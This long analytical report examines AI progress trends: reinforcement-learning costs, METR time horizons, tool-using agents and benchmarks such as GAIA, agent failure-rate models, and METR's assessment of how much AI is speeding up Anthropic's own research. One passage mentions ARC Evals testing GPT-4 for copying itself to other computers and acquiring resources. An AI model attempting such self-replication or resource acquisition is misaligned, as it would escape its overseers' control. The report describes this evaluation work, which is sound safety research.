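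This seems to me the best objection to Ord's forecast. The rising costs in the table follow from arithmetic, so better methods can't change them. But the benefit of each step depends on algorithms and the quality of the training tasks, both of which can improve. Companies may therefore still be able to keep getting more benefit from reinforcement learning, even though Ord shows that they can't keep multiplying the amount of it cheaply.

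### What happened in 2026

In 2024 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. If a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning caused this, the doubling time should return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once that expansion runs out. The two faster years would still leave horizons permanently about ten times longer than they would have been at the slower rate, a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

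The slowdown has not shown up yet. The best models' time horizon on METR's new tasks was already about 40 hours in November. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours, and she had given only about a 20% chance of exceeding 40.

Ord could still be right about the cause even if he is wrong about the date. Companies may have kept up the pace with better reinforcement learning, larger pretraining runs, longer answers or AI help with research. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without knowing how each company divided its compute. If larger training runs account for most of the progress, the limits on money and power will matter sooner.

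### Telling a lasting change from a burst

In the spring of 2026, Todd looked for signs of a new acceleration after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up after a slow period, or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times the size. A company can't increase model size that much every two months. Todd judged that AI's help to researchers was still too small to explain the faster progress.

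Later models should fall back towards the old trend if the faster pace came from a lucky result or an oversized training run, but keep pulling away from it if the cause was a lasting change. Epoch AI's scores for the following months look more like a return to trend.

| Date | Best ECI score so far | Trend for reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2026 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 160.1 |
| 9 June 2026 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 162.0 |
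| 13 August 2026 | 162.5 (no new record) | 164.5 |

Epoch AI fitted the trend partly to the April and June models, so their closeness to it is weak evidence. The August gap is well within the normal scatter. GPT-6 Astra's later score was also close to the trend, but the comparison is approximate because in November Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. These scores show no sign of another acceleration after the one in 2024.

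Todd's second indicator was revenue, which is harder to inflate than a benchmark score. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Combined growth can accelerate like this even when no company's own growth does. Suppose one company has revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up more of the total each year. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. How long the faster pace lasts depends largely on whether Anthropic can keep growing at that rate once it has few customers left to take from OpenAI.

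Todd also watched the price of renting chips, which had historically fallen by around 30% a year but rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. If better models make each chip do more valuable work, companies should be willing to pay more to rent one, so a long rise would be a sign of lasting acceleration. A shortage of memory or packaging would also raise prices, so the price is informative only alongside figures for how many chips manufacturers are delivering.

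## How do tools and autonomy extend what a model can do?

A developer can extend a finished model by connecting it to other software. In 2023, this was one of the main reasons for expecting AI progress to speed up. Language models were bad at arithmetic and had no information about events after their training, but a calculator and a search engine could cover both weaknesses. A program that repeatedly gave the model the results of its last step and prompted it for the next could turn a chatbot into an agent that carried out its own suggestions. Both additions cost very little compared with training, and developers could add them again to every better model. On this view, the gains from tools, autonomy and better models would multiply.

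### From a tool call to an agent

A language model can only produce text, so a tool call is a piece of text in an agreed format. The scaffold's instructions list the available tools and explain how to call them. When the model writes something like "calculator(340/400)", the scaffold pauses the model, runs the calculator, adds 0.85 to the text and lets the model continue.

The model also has to learn when a call is worth making. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained one to do this from a handful of examples per tool. The model first went through ordinary text and proposed places for a call. In the sentence "The bakery sold 340 of its 400 loaves, or 85%", for example, it might propose a calculator call just before "85%". Software then ran every proposed call, and the researchers kept a call only if

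L_without − L_with ≥ τ.

L_with is the model's prediction error on the next few words when it has seen the call and its result. L_without is its error with no call, or with a call but no result, whichever is lower. The threshold τ is the minimum amount by which a call must reduce the error to be kept. Knowing that 340/400 is 0.85 makes "85%" easy to predict, so that call is kept, while a search for the history of bread would be discarded. The researchers then trained the model further on the text with the kept calls included, so nobody had to label which sentences needed a tool.

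Toolformer made isolated calls. Yao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had already described a loop in which each result could change the next move. The name is short for "reason and act". If A is the set of actions that the outside software accepts, such as a search, the agent chooses from the larger set

Â = A ∪ L,

where L is the space of language. A move from L is a thought. It changes nothing outside the model, but it joins the context, which is the text the model reads before its next move. An action returns an observation, such as a page of search results, and that joins the context too. Asked whether a novelist outlived her brother, an agent might write that it needs the brother's name, search for it, read the result, write that it now needs two dates of death, and search again.

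It is less clear whether the written thoughts caused the early gains. *ReAct* taught models the loop through a few worked examples in the prompt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied those examples on AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. Success depended mainly on how closely the examples resembled the task, and replacing words in them with synonyms could lower the success rate. The models seem to have imitated a similar solution more than they planned a new one. Yao and colleagues had suggested training on more tasks and adding reinforcement learning, which is roughly what the developers of reasoning models later did.

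### Pricing tools in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the most careful case for cheap gains of this kind in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They compared enhancements by how much extra training would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a benchmark when it has a tool. If a model without the tool would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

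Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. Learning to use tools therefore improved Toolformer's results on those tests by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

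| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, which browses the web | Over 13 on factual questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step working | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
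| A trained checker that picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

The agent and the checker took little compute to build but a lot to run, so part of their gain comes from using more compute on each answer. Davidson and colleagues compared published scores and ran no experiments of their own. This usually gave only a lower bound on the gain, and they had little confidence in any single figure. A calculator can improve a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times the training compute would, but the extra training would make the model more useful because it improves nearly everything.

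Even a large gain on every task would not necessarily make progress accelerate. Suppose tools and a loop improve every model, old or new, as much as ten times the training compute would. At the 12.5-fold annual growth in effective compute estimated earlier, that puts every model about 11 months ahead, but the pace stays the same. For progress to accelerate, the multiplier has to grow as models improve. If it rose from 10 to 20 within a year, effective compute would grow 25-fold that year.

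Davidson and colleagues left open how the gain changes with scale, which probably depends on the enhancement. A calculator substitutes for an ability, so it should help less once the model can do the sums itself. Toolformer was a small model, so it had a lot to gain. A loop, by contrast, is useless to a model that can't carry out the steps, and becomes more useful as the model carries them out more reliably. Davidson and colleagues noted that many enhancements start to work only when a model is large enough, and that asking for step-by-step working usually helps bigger models more.

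### Why the agents of 2023 disappointed

GPT-4 was apparently still too small to benefit much from running in a loop. Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, let GPT-4 break a goal into smaller tasks, act on them and set itself new ones. It drew enormous attention but mostly didn't work.

ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, had tested early versions of GPT-4 before the release and found them ineffective at copying themselves to other computers or acquiring resources without help. In its first published study that year, the group tested four simple agents, built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, on 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

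*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, November 2023) introduced a test of 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as browsing the web and reading files. Each has one unambiguous answer. People scored 92%. GPT-4 with plugins, the tools that ChatGPT then offered, scored 15%, even though a person had chosen suitable plugins for it. *Eliza* (2025), a paper on a later agent system, lists GPT-4 alone at 4% and Auto-GPT, which runs GPT-4 in a loop without human help, at 5%. Auto-GPT did better than GPT-4 alone on the easiest of the three levels (15% against 10%) but worse on the middle one, and neither answered any of the hardest questions correctly.

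Kwa and colleagues later read 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a newer model. The older model tended to repeat actions that had already failed. The newer one was much better at adapting to its mistakes and using tools, though it still struggled when it got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

GAIA scores rose quickly after 2023.

| System | Year | GAIA score |
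|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT | 2023 | 5% |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 2023 | 15% |
| Omne, built on GPT-4o and o1-preview | 2024 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4 in a general-purpose scaffold | 2025 | 65% |
| People | 2023 | 92% |

The third score comes from *Long Term Memory* (2024), whose system, Omne, had a web browser, a search engine, a file reader and a separate reasoning model to consult. The fourth comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). The figures aren't strictly comparable. Omne answered questions whose answers Mialon and colleagues keep secret, whereas the 2025 result is from 165 questions with public answers, some of which may have been in training data. But contamination is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 15% to 65%.

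METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that time horizons on OSWorld and WebArena, two benchmarks that test operating a computer through its screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks but were growing at similar rates. If time horizons double every four months, computer use lags by roughly two years. If both trends have held since, the computer-use agents of late 2026 are about where software agents were in late 2024.

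METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its measurements, attributes part of the gap to poor perception, which more looping can't fix. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes.

### How small errors limit long tasks

An agent may need to get hundreds of steps right in a row, whereas a chatbot needs to give only one right answer. If each step has the same probability of success and mistakes are never corrected, the formula from Dziri and colleagues' work on multiplication gives these results.

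| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 13 | 4 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks with ten times as many steps at the same overall success rate. This is the best argument for compounding, because it explains how an ordinary improvement in a model can become a very large one when the model runs in a loop. It also explains Auto-GPT's failures. At 95% per step, an agent gets through 50 steps only about 8% of the time, so a model could seem impressive in conversation and still fail at most long tasks on its own.

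Correcting a mistake has the same effect as avoiding it. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This makes the change Kwa and colleagues saw in the failed runs more important than it may seem.

### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this arithmetic to METR's data. Instead of counting steps, he assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

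S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Here t is the task's length in human time and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under this model, an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't complete a 16-hour task simply by doing another eight hours of work, because it has to succeed at both halves.

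Ord's model needs only one number for each agent, its 50% horizon h, while METR's curve needs two. Ord's model therefore predicts the horizon at any other success rate p as h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), which makes the 80% horizon 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise.

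Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, does not closely fit newer AI models. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.1. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes. Opus 4.6 therefore either fails more often on short tasks or succeeds more often on long ones than an agent with a constant failure rate would.

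One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines wear out and how patients survive:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If κ is below 1, the rate falls over time, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton got values between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. If the failure rate does fall, that is encouraging, because it would suggest that agents recover from their mistakes, or at least settle into a task.

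But the misfit doesn't show that, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that at every length, 40% of tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 75 minutes, and 60% are easy, with a half-life of 45 hours. Within each task, the failure rate is constant. Averaged over the tasks, the 50% horizon is 11.9 hours and the 80% horizon is 1 hour 9 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.6. The failure rate appears to fall only because the agent tends to fail the hard tasks early, so the runs that continue are mostly on easy tasks.

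Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper, and Zhao (2026) proved the general result in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If a curve of METR's kind gives an 80% horizon no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, it could have come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from tasks in which the failure rate rises. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve could also have come from tasks in which the failure rate falls. If each task contributes only an average success rate at its length, no amount of data can distinguish these three explanations.

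Repeated runs of the same task help show whether tasks differ a lot in difficulty. If they do, an agent that solves a task once will usually solve it again. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous (all successes or all failures), compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. After allowing for differences between tasks, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall over the course of a task, and for several of the strongest models they seemed to rise.

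That result also requires that the start of a long task be no harder than a short task. Zhao tested this on chains of simple sums, with each step using the previous answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 when they opened a 48-step task. The main cause was probably the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added just 144 tokens. With a second model and chains twice as long, the success rate on the shared steps fell by 31.5 percentage points.

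Zhao's experiments used arithmetic puzzles and small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to Opus 4.6 repairing software. Still, the results undermine the assumption behind the table of steps above, that a step is as likely to succeed in a long task as in a short one. Longer tasks can be harder from the first step, and so can tasks that take people longer for reasons unrelated to the number of steps.

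Some of the misfit also comes from careless failures on very easy tasks, which flatten METR's curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, and its ratio to the 50% horizon more than doubled. A separate correction for errors in the task lengths gave a ratio of about 0.17. The true ratio is probably below Ord's 0.32, but 0.1 is too low.

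The uncertainty matters most for work that has to be nearly perfect. The next table shows Opus 4.6's horizons under three curves. All three have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and the last two also match METR's 80% horizon.

| Success required | Constant failure rate | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 18 minutes | 15 minutes |
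| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds | 7 seconds |

Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted better for seven models and the Weibull curve fitted better for another seven, so the data don't favour either. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Some work isn't worth delegating below 98% reliability, and nobody knows the relevant horizon for that work to within a factor of ten.

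The best way to use an unreliable agent depends on why it fails. If it fails at random, running it again will often succeed, provided somebody can tell a good result from a bad one. If it fails because some tasks are harder for it than others, a second run will mostly repeat the first, and it is more useful to learn which tasks suit the agent. In the example with two kinds of task, the 80% horizon is over 14 hours on the easy kind and 24 minutes on the hard kind. A user who could tell them apart would get far more out of the agent than the average of 1 hour 9 minutes suggests. GPT-5's results were consistent from run to run on most of METR's two-hour tasks, which suggests that success depends more on the task than on luck.

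### What scaffolds still add

If better models gained more from scaffolds, the most elaborate scaffolds should by now far outperform a simple loop. METR (2026) tested this in February by running Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple ReAct loop and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which can also start helper agents to search code or plan. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's own Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several propose an action and others rate the proposals. Claude Code and Codex have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, and each company has tuned its product for its own models.

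The products, Claude Code and Codex, had no clear advantage. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of the time horizon, argues instead that much of the recent improvement in real work came from Claude Code and Codex, not from better models, and that METR's usual measurements miss this because they use METR's own scaffolds. The February comparison largely answers that objection for tasks an agent does alone. It doesn't settle the larger claim, because METR's tasks have no user, while people mostly use these products interactively, checking and correcting the agent's work as they go. A product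 could therefore make programmers much faster without improving METR's results. With no user present, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end after the plan had turned out badly.

Scaffolds still affect cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran o4-mini on GAIA in two scaffolds. With little reasoning in a general-purpose scaffold, the model scored 58% for $73. With a lot of reasoning in a scaffold designed for web research, it scored 56% for $185. The two-point difference is too small to mean much on 165 questions, but the second setup cost two and a half times as much.

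In Zhao's experiments, when the model did steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate fell back to roughly that of a short task. A scaffold that splits a long job into short ones could therefore also make a model much more reliable, as long as it can check each intermediate result before passing it on. Programmers can often do that with automatic tests, but in a research project or a negotiation, the intermediate results may be as hard to check as the final one.

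The 2023 argument was right that better models and autonomy reinforce each other. A loop that added one point to GPT-4's score on GAIA now supports agents that do days of work. In METR's comparison, the simplest version of that loop did about as well as a company's product, so most of the gain must have come from the models. The models can use the loop because developers trained them with reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve tools.

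The argument was also wrong about the cost of that training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the enhancements of 2023 cost less than 1% as much as a training run. By mid-2025, xAI appeared to be spending as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Not all of that compute went to tools and agents, but autonomy was no longer something anyone could add cheaply to a finished model.

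## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Companies that build agents capable of days of programming can use them to write training code, launch experiments and work out why a run crashed, so each model should help researchers finish the next one sooner. Bengio and colleagues made this argument in 2023 but didn't estimate the effect. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published figures on their own research teams, and METR has spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. The estimates range from 1.1-fold to 12-fold, partly because some are for how much more each researcher gets done and others are for how much faster the models improve.

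### From faster researchers to faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends half of each week coding and the other half planning, reading and discussing results. If AI makes the coding g times as fast and nothing else changes, a week's work takes

1/2 + 1/(2g)

of a week. Coding at five times the old speed cuts that to 0.6 of a week, a labour uplift of 1.67. Even instant coding leaves half a week of other work, so the uplift cannot exceed 2. Engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. It assumes that the researcher keeps to the old mix of tasks, which may not hold once code is nearly free. A researcher might, for instance, run ten versions of an experiment instead of planning one carefully.

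Researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for chips. METR's Thomas Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = U^0.55 × K^0.45,

where U is labour uplift and K is the growth in computing power. If K stays at 1, an uplift of 3 speeds up research only 1.8 times, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of 3.5.

Better research is also only one source of better models, because companies keep training on more chips as well. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, therefore argues that a modest rise in the overall pace requires a very large labour uplift. Suppose algorithms supplied a share s of past growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to go P times as fast, algorithms must improve

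1 + (P − 1)/s

times as fast. To double the pace, they must improve three times as fast if s is a half, or 2.5 times as fast if s is two-thirds. Cotra uses roughly this range. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms, the uplift has to be the square of that speed-up. After allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra gets an uplift of 4 to 9.

The same steps in reverse, with s at a half, show how little of a large uplift reaches the models.

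| Labour uplift | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The figures in the table are for the start of a speed-up. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work, and a company needs a rising uplift just to keep up the faster pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of progress at double the original pace, a company would need an uplift of around 10 to maintain it.

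### Eight times as much code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few per cent before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code rather than its quality.

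Kwa tried to work out what labour uplift the figure implies, in a note whose conclusion some colleagues at METR reject. The simplest version treats research output as

Y = q^β × r^(1−β),

where q is the amount of code, r is the amount of all other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises M-fold and other work stays the same, the uplift is M^β. With M at 8 and β at a half, that is √8, or about 2.8.

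This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. Economists use σ to measure how well one input, here extra code, can make up for a shortage of another, here other work. It is lower if the two kinds of work are useful only together, like left and right shoes, and higher if one can replace the other. Kwa tried a range of values.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
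|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimated uplift hardly changes with σ, which measures how well extra code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, sensible researchers spend little time coding, so only an enormous hourly speed-up could have produced eight times as much code, and the hours saved go into other work. If it substitutes well, they code nearly all day, and a modest speed-up is enough. The two cases give similar estimates partly by luck, because the estimate happens to be least sensitive to σ when code output rises about 7.4-fold.

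Amdahl's limit holds only in the extreme case where σ is zero. Research then needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, however fast they could produce it. The eightfold increase in code suggests that the limit of 2 doesn't apply, provided the extra code was worth writing.

The weak point is that AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's early-2025 developer trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Kwa's more detailed model, in which AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more of the increase than this. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI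 wrote most of the code, and it has more than tripled since.

Researchers may also be using AI to produce code that barely matters. METR staff have used it to build a web page for watching their agents and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa's models all assume that people divide their time in whatever way helps research most. But if researchers enjoy directing agents, they may generate code well past the point where it helps, and then the rest of their work could still be a strict bottleneck.

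Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and it would be higher if AI also helped with other work. An uplift of 2.5 makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, by the arithmetic in the first table, so the eightfold figure is compatible with a fairly small change in pace.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* urged the company to state its own estimate precisely, or to leave out the survey if it mostly captures impressions. METR (2026) had similar complaints about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its sample size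 and how it framed its questions. These polls are weak evidence for any particular number, because the developers in METR's first trial judged their own speed so badly.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

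METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| What METR estimated | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Slope of the AECI for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
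| The same slope under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Slope when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval lies well above 1, so random scatter in the scores is unlikely to explain the steeper slope. But the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the method of analysis, and another method gives an estimate of 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration. METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 could be an underestimate.

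The index is also hard to measure for the most capable models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview, most benchmarks were too easy for the model, a different but reasonable choice of benchmarks could have changed its score, and few tests or models linked Anthropic's internal data to the public data. These problems do not clearly imply an overestimate, but they make it harder to tell a doubling from a 50% increase.

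METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. According to the same notes, Anthropic was still crediting human research in April for the upward bend in its index. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's central figures of 2 and 80% imply that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and they moved their forecasts forward as a result. Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 gives almost the same number. The same calculation with METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 gives 1.2 and 2.4, without allowing for uncertainty about the 80%.

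These estimates are only loosely consistent with those of the labour uplift. By the arithmetic in the first table, AI must provide an uplift of nearly 6 to make progress 1.7 times as fast, and more if improvements have been getting harder to find. Cotra notes that some Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 with the company's internal models, but Kwa's estimate for the spring was 2.5. Kwa counted only coding, and the models have improved since. Still, unless the uplift more than doubled within a few months, METR's estimate is too high, Kwa's is too low, or AI causes less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

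### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version, writes that the redactions cover the reasons for thinking AI is now the main cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that they also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

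Outsiders can partly check whether Anthropic's models are improving faster by testing the ones it has released, but they can't check the 80% figure, which is a guess by people who saw the evidence. METR writes that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR researchers who worked on the assessment judged that the pace of improvement had about doubled.

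There are still reasons to take the guess seriously. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. People who change their minds after seeing private data are more persuasive than people who find what they expected. Anthropic's interests are mixed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also calling for the industry to slow down, and evidence that AI is speeding up its own development invites regulation.

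METR also found Anthropic more cautious in public than in private. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to 2.

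The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning threshold. The company crosses the threshold when its overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that it already had.

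METR had disagreed with Anthropic on this subject before. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion, because its argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report also relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, such as Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

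### A jump or a steeper slope?

Mythos Preview may have been a one-off jump, which would make the trend around it look steeper than it is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above that trend. If the underlying pace stayed at 13.6 points a year but scores jumped by 5.8 points halfway through a year of evenly spaced models, a straight line fitted to that year would rise by about 22 points, 1.6 times the old rate.

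A one-time jump at Mythos Preview can't fully explain the faster progress, because later models would then have improved at the old pace. METR also plotted several of Anthropic's unreleased models, and they kept improving faster than that. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks a one-time jump was a reasonable reading of the public models alone.

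A jump can still account for some of it. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, made it 1.69 times as steep. The chart has too few models to show which version is right. dprkay suspects that progress is now about twice as fast as it used to be, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

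On one of dprkay's charts, the smaller Opus models improve by 34.8 points a year, while the larger Mythos models improve by 27 to 29. Opus can't keep up that rate for long without overtaking Mythos. One possible explanation is distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. That would let Opus improve quickly after Mythos arrived, but the gain would stop once Opus had caught up.

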